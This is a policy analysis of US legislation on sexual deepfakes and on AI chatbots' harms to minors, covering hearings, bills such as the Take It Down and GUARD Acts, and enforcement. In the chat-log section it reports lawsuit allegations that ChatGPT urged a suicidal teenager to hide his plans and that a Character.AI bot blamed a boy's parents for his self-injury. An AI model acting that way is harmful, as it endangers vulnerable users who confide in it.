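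The Manis' most persistent request was for school policies on AI. Francesca told Cruz that if her school had had one, she wouldn't have been sitting there. Congress has little direct control over school discipline, and Cruz could only say he hoped districts would respond to the new crime by writing their own policies.

The law also fits the girls' cases less well than the hearing suggested. McAdams said everyone in her daughter's social group had seen the images within 24 hours, so removal after 48 hours would have come too late to stop them from first spreading, though it would have spared her months of asking for them to be taken down. She also expected the bill to put minors in jail, but federal prosecutors rarely charge anyone under 18, so the boys who made the images are among the offenders the Act is least likely to reach.

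At least one phrase in the law came from the advocates' side. Andrea Powell, who works with victims of sexual exploitation, told the Dallas hearing that "deepfake" was the abusers' term. She preferred "sexual digital forgery", which she credited to Mary Anne Franks, a law professor and president of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which fights image-based sexual abuse. The Act calls AI-made images "digital forgeries". Franks did not testify in March, but a member put her written statement in the record.

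### How much the testimony mattered

The timing suggests that the girls did not inspire the bill. Joseph Morelle, a New York Democrat, introduced a House bill on intimate deepfakes in 2022, a year before the boys in Westfield and Aledo made their images, and the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative helped him draft it. By his account, Cruz met McAdams and Berry just before he unveiled his own bill. Fourteen senators already backed it at introduction, and he told the Dallas audience that more than 40 organizations supported it, which is hard to arrange in a few days. His staff may have known of the Texas case earlier, though, so the families could still have influenced the draft.

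Cruz told the witnesses he hoped their stories would "help build momentum to drive Congress to act", and he asked for a markup as soon as possible. He didn't credit them with any provision. A sponsor would gain by saying that a victim had written a clause, so his silence is fairly convincing evidence that none of them did.

The testimony may have had more effect on the agenda, but it wasn't the only influence. In January 2024, AI-made sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift got at least 45 million views on X before the platform removed them. Gerald Connolly, the top Democrat on Mace's subcommittee, and several other members mentioned the incident at the March hearing. So did McAdams, who said the images of her daughter would have come down immediately "if we had been Taylor Swift". Swift's fame got the subject into the news, and the girls' cases were evidence that the problem also affected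 people who weren't famous.

The bill's failure in 2024 is the best evidence that it needed more than testimony to become law. The Senate passed it that December, after all three hearings. House leaders put it in a year-end spending package, but the package collapsed, and the bill died when that Congress ended in January. Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, his Democratic cosponsor, reintroduced it. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent in February 2025 (Law360, *Ohio Man First To Be Convicted Under Anti-Revenge Porn Law*, 2026), and the House passed it 409 to 2 in April.

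Melania Trump's support came between the two attempts to pass the bill. In March 2025 the First Lady held a discussion of it at the Capitol with both girls, and she brought Berry to the president's address to Congress. The FTC's chairman thanked her for the law when enforcement began. To House Republicans, her support made the bill a White House priority. But House leaders had already been willing to pass it the previous December, so she may have made its passage faster and more certain without being the reason for it. Her support also isn't fully separate from the testimony, because she made her case with the same two girls.

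The platforms had little reason to oppose the bill. Cruz said in Dallas that it had industry support, and Meta and Snap, Snapchat's parent company, later backed it publicly. They already had most of the systems they needed to comply, because the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law, gives platforms a strong incentive to remove copyrighted material when its owner complains. Cruz said his bill borrowed that mechanism. Turkheimer pointed out that a clip from *Saturday Night Live* is taken down almost at once, while images of sexual abuse keep spreading.

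In March, the trade association NetChoice, which represents large technology companies, had set out a position that suited those companies even better. Its general counsel, Carl Szabo, said AI was already heavily regulated and that the main need was to prosecute "bad actors", though he agreed that the law on child sexual abuse images had gaps. The Take It Down Act went further by giving platforms a duty. But platforms had a year to prepare, they face one regulator, and victims can't sue them under the Act, so they gave up much less than they would have if parents they ignored could take them to court.

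The evidence suggests that the girls and their mothers made an existing bill easier to pass. As its public faces, they made it hard for either party to oppose, and they gave the First Lady a cause that already had a bill. Without them, Congress might well have passed something similar, but probably later.

### Enforcement so far

Prosecutors could bring charges for the new crime as soon as Trump signed the Act. The first conviction came on April 7, 2026, when James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, pleaded guilty. He had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone and had harassed at least six women with real and AI-made nude images, according to the Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. He sent some of the images to a victim's coworkers. He also made sexual images using the faces of boys from his community.

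In September a judge sentenced Strahler to 15 years, according to 404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. That is far above the Act's maximum terms, and most of the sentence probably rests on older laws, because he also admitted to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. His harassment ran from December 2024 to June 2025, so the Act could apply only to what he published in the last few weeks. He might have gone to prison for a long time without the Act, which would matter more in a case where the only offense was posting a deepfake of an adult.

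Cruz welcomed the conviction, saying "Big Tech can no longer turn a blind eye" to such material, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Klobuchar TAKE IT DOWN Act Leads to Conviction*. But Strahler's case concerned one man's conduct, and the platforms' duty had not yet taken effect in April 2026.

The FTC began enforcing the Take It Down Act's removal requirement on May 19 and opened a website for complaints (FTC). The week before, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had written to 15 companies, including Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and X, to remind them of the deadline. The agency then warned 12 companies that run "nudify" tools, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a nude one. It told them they appeared to be breaking the law because they gave victims no way to request removal (FTC).

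The FTC's letters to the nudify companies show the limits of the Act. The FTC objects to the missing complaint form because the Act doesn't ban the tools themselves. A company could in principle add a form, answer requests within 48 hours and go on selling a product whose purpose is to make sexual deepfakes. The FTC also states in its template letter that the letter "does not reflect a formal determination" of a violation (FTC).

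Four months later the agency was still collecting complaints. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), a September 23 alert, told people what to do if 48 hours had passed without a response. Warnings and alerts cost companies nothing, so the first penalty will be much better evidence of whether a parent in McAdams's position can now get an answer without a senator's help.

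### Objections to the takedown rule

Civil liberties groups mostly accepted the new criminal offense but objected to the 48-hour removal rule. They argued that the rule covers more kinds of images than the offense does, since the removal section doesn't repeat exceptions such as the one for matters of public concern. They also said that platforms with two days to decide would rely on automated filters, and that people could use false complaints to remove lawful pictures, including journalism and consensual adult material. Some feared that an administration would enforce the rule selectively. Trump gave them a reason for concern in his March 2025 address to Congress, when he joked that he would use the bill himself because nobody was treated worse online.

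The penalties give platforms a reason to remove lawful pictures. Suppose someone reports a picture and the platform's moderators are 95 percent sure that it's lawful. If they leave it up and are wrong, the company risks a penalty of up to $53,088, so leaving it up has an expected cost of up to about $2,650. Removing it costs the company almost nothing, because the Act protects platforms that take down lawful material in good faith. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, warned that the penalties could lead to blanket removal, as has happened under copyright law. Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site, took her warning from the trade publication CyberScoop.

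The sponsors answered concerns about overremoval by saying that platforms already remove copyrighted songs and films on request, and that the bill's definitions were narrow. The copyright comparison is fair on whether companies are able to remove posts, but it is a weak defense against overremoval. Copyright law lets the person who posted something send a counter-notice and get it restored, and the Take It Down Act has no such step. The narrow definitions do more to protect people from prosecution than to protect posts from removal.

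Waldman had made the better case for the sponsors at the March hearing. He argued that the First Amendment doesn't protect these images any more than it protects fraud or defamation, and that state supreme courts in Minnesota and Illinois had upheld laws against sharing real ones. His argument answers critics who say that Congress can't restrict the images at all. Most critics of the takedown rule, however, objected that platforms would remove lawful pictures by mistake.

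The objection was more credible because some of it came from advocates for victims. When the House passed the bill, the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative welcomed the new criminal offense but said the takedown provision was open to misuse and would probably be counterproductive for victims. The Dallas hearing would have been a good place to debate this, while there was still time to add a counter-notice, but Cruz's witnesses included nobody who would raise it.

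Overremoval is so far a reasonable prediction, while the witnesses had lived through platforms' failure to remove sexual deepfakes. Leaving a deepfake up also does more harm than wrongly removing a lawful photo, because a platform can restore the photo a week later, but nobody can undo a week in which a whole school sees a fake nude of a 14-year-old. That supports a short deadline, and it is compatible with letting the person who posted a picture appeal afterwards.

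### Two bills that stalled

The DEFIANCE Act would let victims of intimate deepfakes sue people who shared the images, or who produced or possessed them intending to disclose them. The Senate first passed a version in July 2024 and passed the current one in January 2026, after users of Grok, the chatbot built into X, had made large numbers of sexualized images of real people. The House hadn't taken it up by November 17, when the reality television star Paris Hilton joined advocates at a press conference to demand a vote, according to *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026).

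The NO FAKES Act would give everyone control over realistic digital copies of their voice and likeness. Famous performers have spoken in support of it or similar bills. The country singer Lainey Wilson testified at a House Judiciary subcommittee hearing in Los Angeles in February 2024, the singer FKA twigs at a Senate hearing that April, and the country singer Martina McBride at another in May 2025. The House Judiciary Committee's record of the Los Angeles hearing includes an article on Nicki Minaj and Cardi B's support for a related House bill. Sponsors reintroduced the NO FAKES Act in April 2025, but it hasn't become law.

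| | Take It Down Act | DEFIANCE Act | NO FAKES Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Intimate images, real or AI-made | Intimate deepfakes | Digital copies of anyone's voice or likeness |
| Who can bring a case | Prosecutors and the FTC | Victims | The person copied, or a company that holds the rights |
| Who is at risk | People who publish images; platforms that don't remove them | People who make, share or hold images | People who make copies, makers of copying tools, and platforms |
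| Result | Law since May 2025 | Passed the Senate, January 2026 | Not law |

The bill that became law is the only one in the table without a right to sue, so liability could explain why the others have not passed. This is plausible for the NO FAKES Act, which would expose companies to many lawsuits. Yet two of those companies, YouTube and OpenAI, endorsed the 2025 version, which protects platforms that remove unauthorized copies when someone complains.

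The NO FAKES Act also has problems that the Take It Down Act didn't. Hardly anyone will defend a fake nude of a teenager, but an imitation of a famous voice may be satire or part of a documentary. Performers' interests differ from those of the companies that employ them, so testimony from a sympathetic singer doesn't settle who should own the right that the bill creates. Jennifer Rothman, a law professor who testified in Los Angeles, has warned that such a law could let companies gain control of a performer's digital likeness.

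Liability is an even weaker explanation for the DEFIANCE Act's trouble. Most defendants would be individuals, and NetChoice had said they were the right people to pursue. The bill might reach a company whose own AI system makes the images, as Grok did, which would give some firms a reason to resist it. Still, no senator objected when it passed by unanimous consent in January. That doesn't show enthusiasm for the bill, though, and House leaders can let a bill die without explaining why.

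House members may also feel they have already dealt with the subject. They can tell a worried parent that intimate deepfakes are a federal crime, which wasn't true in 2024. The DEFIANCE Act has no supporter as useful with House Republicans as the First Lady was for the Take It Down Act. Its main sponsor, Richard Durbin of Illinois, is a Democrat who retires in January 2027.

It is also unclear how many victims the DEFIANCE Act would help. Waldman told the March hearing that lawsuits are expensive, put the whole burden on the victim, and often end with a defendant who can't pay. He wanted victims to be able to sue, but alongside criminal penalties. Toups never found out who had posted the pictures of her, so she would have had nobody to sue for sharing them. But the original website closed only after she and other women sued it, which is a good reason to want both civil and criminal laws.

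Suits against platforms face other obstacles, including Section 230 and arbitration, a private process that many companies' terms of use require in place of a lawsuit. On November 16, Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a bill to stop companies from enforcing such terms when a minor has been harmed online. Mollenkamp reports that another of their bills, which would let victims of child sexual abuse sue platforms that recklessly facilitated it, was part of an amendment to the Senate's annual defense bill. Senators were therefore willing to consider much heavier liability for companies than the DEFIANCE Act would impose. The DEFIANCE Act needs a House vote before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, or its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

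## Bereaved parents, the Senate and the GUARD Act, 2025–2026

At a Senate hearing on September 16, 2025, three parents testified about chatbots and their sons, and Durbin and Josh Hawley said repeatedly that families should be able to take technology companies to court. This was more than a year before the two introduced their arbitration bill. Six weeks after the hearing, Hawley introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban companion chatbots (AI products that simulate a continuing personal relationship) for minors. The parents helped make chatbots a priority in both chambers, but by early December 2026 none of the resulting bills had become law, and the GUARD Act had never included a right to sue.

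### The hearing of September 16, 2025

Hawley chaired the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism, and Durbin was its ranking member. They heard five witnesses, according to the official record, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2025).

Matthew Raine of California spoke about his son Adam, who died by suicide at 16 in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Megan Garcia, a lawyer from Florida, spoke about her son Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide at 14 after using Character.AI, an app where people chat with invented characters. A mother from East Texas, who testified as "Jane Doe", said her son had begun to injure himself after using the same app and was living in a treatment center. All three parents had sued, Raine against OpenAI and the mothers against Character.AI's maker, its founders and Google. Their claims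 that chatbots caused the harm were allegations in those lawsuits.

The other two witnesses were Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns for children's safety online, and the psychologist Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association (APA).

Nobody spoke for a chatbot company. Hawley said he had asked Mark Zuckerberg to come or send someone, and had invited other executives, whom he did not name. Senator Marsha Blackburn twice read out her office phone number for Zuckerberg to call. Meta was an odd main target, since none of the three families was suing it.

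Six of the subcommittee's 11 members attended, along with Peter Welch from the full committee. Ted Cruz, who later wrote a rival chatbot bill, did not attend. No witness had a reason to challenge the others, which was also true at Cruz's own hearing in Dallas on sexual deepfakes.

Ahead of the hearing, OpenAI announced that it was developing a version of ChatGPT for teenagers and would use age checks to keep minors off the adult version, according to Axios' *Grieving parents press Congress to act on AI chatbots*. Character.AI sent its sympathies to the families and said it had given senators information earlier in the year. Meta declined to comment.

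Hawley held up Sam Altman's post about teenagers' safety and said it had "just coincidentally" come out that morning. The hearing probably affected the post's timing, but OpenAI had other reasons to act. Raine had sued the company the month before, and the FTC had recently opened an inquiry into chatbots.

### What the chat logs showed

The parents at this hearing had transcripts of their sons' conversations. Raine said he and his wife got into Adam's phone about a week after he died, expecting to find bullying, and found the conversations with ChatGPT instead. By his account, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. Raine said that when Adam wrote that he wanted his family to discover his plans and stop him, ChatGPT urged him to keep them hidden. Hawley displayed messages in which a Character.AI bot told Doe's son that his parents were to blame for his self-injury.

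Raine's prepared statement, *Written Testimony* (2025), cited Altman's estimate that 1,500 people a week might be talking to ChatGPT about suicide before killing themselves. That number is shocking, but it would be the same whether the chatbot had encouraged those people, done nothing for them, or tried to help and failed. Unlike any statistic, the logs show what the software told one boy when a person in its place could have called for help.

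Companies can also object to tests by saying that real teenagers don't write like test accounts, but they can't say that about messages from Adam Raine. When the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots would hold sexual conversations with minors, a spokesman called such use "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical", according to Blackburn. Torney's evidence was open to the same objection because his researchers had posed as teenagers. Working with Stanford Medicine, they found that Meta's chatbot offered appropriate help in only about one in five conversations with obvious references to suicide.

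Statistics also lost accuracy as people repeated them. Torney first said three in four teenagers were using AI companions. When Durbin asked about the figure, it became three in four children who "have used" them, which could include a child who tried one once. Senator Katie Britt then paired it with another of Torney's figures, that 37 percent of parents knew their children used AI, as though both were about companions.

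But the logs can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. Senator Amy Klobuchar pointed out that ChatGPT had referred Adam to a suicide hotline several times, and a fair reading of the logs has to include those messages. Families may also lack the full record. Garcia said Character.AI had kept her from reading her son's last messages by claiming they were trade secrets.

Parents can bring chat logs to a committee only if they find them. Klobuchar mentioned a girl who died in 2023 and whose parents did not learn until 2025 that she had been talking to a chatbot. The subcommittee heard from three families who had found the messages and hired lawyers. Other families may have lost children in the same way without knowing it, but these three cases could also be among the very worst. Nobody at the hearing had the data to determine how representative they were.

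### What the parents asked for, and what the bill contains

Near the middle of the hearing, Britt asked every witness to name one thing that companies or Congress should do. Their answers and the opening statements provide an unusually clear list of requests to compare with the bill.

Doe wanted independent testing and certification before companies release AI products to children, and she wanted families to be able to go to court. She said Character.AI had forced her case into arbitration under a contract that limited its liability to $100 and that her son had supposedly accepted at 15. Garcia wanted age verification to keep everyone under 18 off chatbots, and wanted companies to release their research.

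Raine's main request was that OpenAI guarantee ChatGPT was safe or withdraw GPT-4o, the model Adam had used. He told Britt that parental controls were the "very, very minimum". He didn't want a chatbot talking to a 20-year-old the way ChatGPT had talked to Adam, either. He said ChatGPT already shut down some conversations on politically sensitive topics, so OpenAI could make it do the same for suicide.

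Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, his main Democratic partner, introduced the GUARD Act on October 28, 2025. The Judiciary Committee replaced its whole text in April 2026. The printed bill, the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025), contains both versions.

| Request | Who made it | October 2025 version | April 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep minors off companion chatbots | Garcia (who wanted them off all chatbots), Torney | Yes | Yes |
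| Verify users' ages | Garcia, Torney | For every chatbot | For companion chatbots only |
| Remind users that the chatbot isn't human | Prinstein | At the start and every 30 minutes | At the start |
| Stop chatbots from posing as therapists | Prinstein | Yes | Yes |
| Stop chatbots from encouraging suicide | Raine | A crime, whatever the user's age; fine of up to $100,000 | A crime if the user is a minor; fine of up to $250,000 |
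| Test products before release | Doe, Garcia, Torney | No | No |
| Make companies release their research | Garcia | No | No |
| Let families sue in open court | Doe | No | No |
| Leave states free to regulate | Garcia, Raine, Torney | Yes, if state law is at least as protective | Yes, on the same condition |

The October version gave the witnesses much of what they wanted, but it is hard to say which of them influenced it. Garcia asked for age checks and a ban for minors, and so did Torney, whose organization works on such rules. California had also enacted a companion chatbot law two weeks before the October version. There is no public draft from before the hearing to compare with the bill.

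The committee added none of the parents' requests to the bill, and several of its changes go against them. Raine lost the most. He had wanted protection for 20-year-olds as well as 16-year-olds, but the committee's version limits the suicide offense to minors. It also drops age checks for chatbots that aren't companions, a category that may include ChatGPT.

Whether ChatGPT counts as a companion depends on the bill's revised definition. The October version covered chatbots designed to simulate friendship, emotional interaction or therapy. The April version goes by what a chatbot does, and covers one that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction and also responds to a user's emotional disclosures, shows lasting affection, or keeps up a persona. Medill News Service, run by Northwestern University's journalism school, reported that the bill treats companions differently from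 chatbots like ChatGPT, but the conversations that Raine described seem to fit the new definition. OpenAI would presumably argue that a general assistant doesn't become a companion just because some people confide in it, and a court would have to decide.

The April version also raised the maximum fine. If a court treated each underage account as a separate violation, 1,000 accounts could cost a company $250 million. But the bill no longer gives the attorney general a specific power to issue subpoenas under the Act, and it forbids regulations that add requirements not in the text.

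The April version may simply be better drafted. Under the October version, a company could commit the sexual-content offense by recklessly offering a chatbot that "poses a risk" of soliciting minors, whereas the April version requires the chatbot to actually engage in the conduct. Narrower crimes are easier to defend in court against claims that they punish protected speech. The record doesn't show who asked for each change, so it would be unfair to call them all concessions to industry.

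### The vote of April 30, 2026

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act by 22 votes to 0. Parents attended the meeting but did not testify. The committee's *Results of Executive Business Meeting* (2026) lists votes and amendments but no witnesses, and Josh Hawley's office described the parents as having watched. The belief that they testified probably comes from members' speeches. Medill News Service reported that Hawley shared testimonials from families in attendance, which is easy to misread as testimony by the families.

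Matthew and Maria Raine, Megan Garcia and another mother, Mandi Furniss, attended the Senate committee meeting that advanced the GUARD Act, according to the National Parents Union's *NPU Applauds Bipartisan Senate Committee Vote Advancing GUARD Act* (2026). Before the meeting, they wrote a letter to the leaders of the Judiciary and Commerce committees, which hundreds of other people also signed. Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* reported that they praised the GUARD Act and warned against proposals with only "the bare minimum safeguards Big Tech is willing to support". Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, had introduced a milder bill a few days earlier.

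Witnesses usually describe a harm and leave lawmakers to choose the remedy. But by April the bereaved parents were choosing between two bills, much as a trade association would. This made them more useful allies for Hawley and gave Cruz a reason to be careful.

The senators agreed less than their unanimous vote suggests. Cruz voted for the bill and immediately called for revisions to the ban, saying that a Texas school had produced extraordinary results by teaching with AI. Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, also supported it but worried about the privacy and security of age checks. Six of the 22 votes, including Padilla's, were cast by proxy. Senators with doubts could vote yes in front of the parents and still hope to change the bill later, since it had to pass the full Senate and the House.

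Blumenthal gave the parents more credit than Cruz had given the deepfake victims in Dallas. In remarks published by his office, he told the committee that the bill "directly resulted" from his work with Hawley, including the hearing with the parents. He also said he and Hawley had been working on AI since 2023, and warned colleagues that companies would send "armies of lawyers and lobbyists" to fight the bill in private.

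### The Commerce Committee's alternatives

Cruz's bill is the CHATBOT Act, which he introduced with Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat. It would let minors keep using chatbots but give their parents more control. Companies would have to offer family accounts, get a parent's consent before a teenager could open an account, and switch on the most protective settings by default. They would also have to refer suicidal minors to crisis services and, if the minor is in a family account, alert the parents. OpenAI's approval of the approach, reported by Axios, gave the bereaved parents some reason to think it was weak.

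Yet the CHATBOT Act matches their testimony better than the GUARD Act does in one respect. Garcia had complained that Character.AI had no way to notify an adult when her son wrote about suicide. If a 15-year-old who uses an ordinary chatbot for homework writes to it about killing himself, and the chatbot isn't a companion, the April version of the GUARD Act doesn't require the company to check his age or message his parents. The company could still face prosecution if it recklessly offered a chatbot that induces minors to kill themselves. Cruz's bill would require the company to alert the boy's parents if his account were linked to theirs.

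Doe's experience is the best argument against relying on parents, though it is weaker evidence against Cruz's bill than it first appears. Her son used the app for months despite the screen-time limits and parental controls she had set, but those were general controls on his device, and she trusted the app's 12-plus rating. A family account inside the chatbot might have shown her what was going on.

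On August 5, 2026, the Senate Commerce Committee approved the CHATBOT Act, the Kids Online Safety Act, a study of AI toys, and the Youth AI Privacy Act by voice vote (Senate Commerce Committee, *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*). Parents held up pictures of their dead children (Liu, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*). Cruz thanked them, but they again attended as spectators.

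Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had introduced the Youth AI Privacy Act in March. It would ban advertising to minors through chatbots and limit how companies use what minors tell them. The original bill included a private right of action, but the committee removed it, according to *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group that had endorsed the bill. EPIC still supported the amended bill.

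The committee also dropped a plan for the FTC to decide how long a chatbot may use a minor's personal data to shape its replies. The new text sets a default limit of 30 days, which parents can extend, according to Broadband Breakfast. Cruz argued that a longer memory could help a child learning a language. Maria Cantwell, the committee's top Democrat, replied that unlimited memory was risky for children. Garcia had complained at the September hearing that chatbots' memories captured "psychological profiles" of children.

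The committee adopted Senator Markey's substitute text and four Republican amendments to it, and its published summary doesn't show which of them removed the right to sue. Markey may have given up that right himself to win Republican votes. His office celebrated the unanimous vote, but a parent in Doe's position would still have to rely on officials to enforce the law.

### Objections to age-based chatbot laws

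A company can't exclude minors without checking adults' ages too. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Medill News Service that age checks typically involve a government ID or biometrics such as a face scan. She said this makes them identity checks, which could deter people who want to ask anonymously about politics or a sensitive medical problem.

Huddleston said the bill would require age checks for everyone who uses a chatbot, which was true of the October version. The version the committee adopted covers only companion chatbots and lets companies rely on age information that a bank, phone system or app store already holds. It also bars companies from selling or sharing the data and requires them to delete it when they no longer need it. These changes reduce the privacy problem but do not remove it, because somebody still has to hold the ID, and companies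 unsure whether their chatbot counts as a companion may check everyone to be safe.

Free speech is harder to settle. Garcia said Character.AI had argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's messages, and that the court in her case had so far rejected the argument. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, thought the government would have a strong chance of defeating such claims. Prinstein told senators that the problem was how the products work, such as programming that tricks children into thinking they are talking to a person, and not the content. That distinction supports disclosure rules better than a ban on companions, because the April definition also covers chatbots that simulate an emotional interaction while playing a lasting fictional character. Some of those are games or interactive stories, which have a good claim to First Amendment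 protection.

The CHATBOT Act also faces opposition from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties group. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (2026), Mullin agreed that Congress should hold hearings on AI but objected to imposing the same arrangement on all parents. Cruz's compromise has drawn criticism from civil libertarians who think it interferes too much and from bereaved parents who want a bill that does far more.

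Other critics think Congress is legislating for extreme cases. Ambrose (2026), writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warned against "moral panic" in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* and said many bills copy ineffective social media rules, such as age verification and blanket bans. Ambrose preferred transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Aden Hizkias of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, told Medill News Service that shutting minors out would leave a generation without skills in using AI.

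Hizkias's argument is much stronger against a ban on all chatbots, which Garcia wanted, than against the GUARD Act. Under the Act, minors could still use a chatbot to learn algebra or programming, as long as it didn't act as their friend. Raine asked at the hearing whether young people needed AI companionship at all. None of the critics' examples addresses that question, because a school that teaches well with AI is using it as a tutor.

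Ambrose is right that three cases can't show how common the harm is, or whether a ban would prevent more harm than it causes. Some lonely teenagers may find AI companions helpful, and nobody at the hearing spoke for them. Prinstein acknowledged that researchers still needed to study AI's long-term effects. But the families don't need to show that harm is common to justify a narrow rule. If a chatbot encourages even one child in a million to commit suicide, and a company can prevent this without losing anything useful, the company should have to do so. Raine's point about politically sensitive topics suggests that OpenAI could prevent it this way.

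The parents' evidence therefore supports the GUARD Act's criminal offenses better than its ban. Raine's proposed remedy, a chatbot that refuses to continue such conversations, is the kind of targeted safeguard Ambrose recommends. The ban also depends on the judgment, which Torney and Garcia share, that no current companion is safe enough for minors. Torney's tests support that judgment for some products, and would support it more strongly if an independent regulator replicated the results.

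A coalition including the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology made the opposite complaint about the August package. According to Liu, it said the bills gave some privacy protection to people under 18 but no enforceable rules on AI discrimination or transparency for anyone else. Hearings with bereaved parents naturally produce bills about children, and adults denied a job or an apartment by an algorithm have received no comparable attention in the Senate.

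### The KIDS Act and the duty of care

House Republicans put their chatbot rules in a much larger bill, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act. The Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 28 to 24 in March 2026, after negotiations between the parties broke down. Every Democrat voted no, partly because of the bill's effect on state laws, according to Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package*.

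In June the committee's chair, Brett Guthrie, and its top Democrat, Frank Pallone, agreed on a new text. Republicans appeared to have made concessions on state laws and on when a company counts as knowing that a user is a minor, as Whitford reported in *US House child safety plan shows movement on preemption, ‘knowledge’* (2026). The second concession matters because if a rule applies only when a company actually knows a user's age, the company can avoid the rule by not asking.

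The House passed the bill on June 29 by 267 votes to 117, 11 more than the two-thirds majority it needed under the fast-track procedure. White's *US House passes the KIDS Act* reports that the bill combined 14 proposals and that parents and advocacy groups were among those who objected to it. Its chatbot provision was far milder than the GUARD Act. Voteview's *119th Congress > House > Vote 588* (2026), an academic record of the roll call, summarizes the provision as a requirement to disclose certain information to minors.

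The House and Senate disagreed mainly over a duty of care, a legal duty to prevent harm to minors, which the House had left out. The Senate's Kids Online Safety Act includes it, and an earlier version of that bill passed the Senate 91 to 3 in 2024. Suppose a video app's own researchers find that autoplaying clips past midnight makes depressed teenagers worse, and no law mentions autoplay. A duty of care would require the company to address the harm, while a law that lists particular safeguards would let it keep the feature until Congress amended the law.

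Blumenthal and Blackburn, who wrote the Senate bill, called the House version "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability", according to Blackburn's office. David Inserra of the Cato Institute told Liu that the duty would let the government decide which lawful speech is dangerous to minors. Companies need to know what the law expects of them, and a vague duty might lead them to remove useful material about subjects like suicide or eating disorders. The case for the duty is that companies learn about harms in new products long before legislators do, which is also why Garcia wanted to see their research.

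Cruz's description of the Senate bill mentions social media, games, messaging and video, but not chatbots, so parents whose children used Character.AI might have gained less from its duty of care than families of children harmed by social media. At the September hearing, Blumenthal suggested either adding chatbots to the bill or legislating on them separately. He and Hawley chose a separate bill.

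### Preemption of state laws

Klobuchar ended her questions at the September hearing by asking whether anyone thought Congress should stop states from regulating AI. Garcia and Raine said no, and nobody disagreed. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 that July to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, but by November 2025 Republican lawmakers were trying again, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.

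Federal laws can preempt, or override, state laws on the same matter to different degrees. The GUARD Act would set a minimum. If it required chatbots to remind users once per conversation that they aren't talking to a human, and a state required that reminder every hour, the state's rule would survive. A law that preempts state rules entirely would cancel the hourly reminder, even if Congress put nothing in its place.

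In June 2026 a bipartisan group in the House proposed an AI framework that would override state laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A few days later, Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, described a broader deal in which the Trump administration offered to support the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act and federal age verification if Congress blocked state AI laws. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *Unpacking the scope of the KIDS Act*, wrote that House leaders expected White House support for the KIDS Act, possibly in exchange for backing preemption later.

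Testimony from grieving parents can make such a trade more attractive to its sponsors. Because so many members wanted to pass something for children, the administration could offer a child-safety law in exchange for a policy that AI companies wanted and the parents opposed. The parents would get national rules but could lose chatbot laws in states such as California and Colorado, where families have also been lobbying. Whether they would be better off depends largely on the federal text. A law with a duty of care and a right to sue might justify losing the state laws, but the KIDS Act that the House passed had no duty of care.

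Ambrose makes the best case for a single national standard. States have introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills, and a company that has to follow many different sets of rules may spend more on lawyers without making children safer. That is a reasonable argument for passing a strong federal law, but it doesn't justify overriding state laws before Congress has passed one.

### Effects on the agenda and on the law

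The parents seem to have had a strong effect on the legislative agenda. At the hearing, Blumenthal said his existing AI framework might cover chatbots, but that what the parents described "demands action on its own as a separate issue". Six weeks later he became the GUARD Act's lead Democratic sponsor. By August 2026 senators had also introduced the CHATBOT and Youth AI Privacy Acts, a bill by John Curtis and Adam Schiff on children's safety and privacy with chatbots, and one by Andy Kim and Jon Husted to stop chatbots from encouraging self-harm or behaving romantically with children. Representatives Valerie Foushee and Blake Moore introduced a House version of the GUARD Act on the day of the Senate committee's vote.

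The hearing was only one source of pressure for the GUARD Act. Newspapers had published Meta's internal chatbot rules the month before, and states were already working on their own bills. But the parents also created much of the other pressure. Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024, and Doe told senators that hearing about Garcia gave her the courage to sue. It makes more sense to credit the families' whole campaign, in the courts, the press and the Senate, than the hearing alone.

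The parents had a limited effect on the text, and it shrank as the bills moved forward. They got, or at least helped advocates get, a ban on companions for minors, age checks and criminal penalties into the GUARD Act. The committee then narrowed the age checks and the offenses. The act never included the parents' requests for product testing, published research or a right to sue.

The right to sue is the most surprising omission, since senators had promoted it more than any other remedy at the hearing. Durbin said it was the quickest way to change companies' behavior, and Hawley said they wouldn't change until they faced a jury. Both already had separate liability bills, finished or in preparation, which may explain the omission. Leaving it out also made a unanimous vote easier, because senators who disagree about lawsuits could support fines that only the government can seek.

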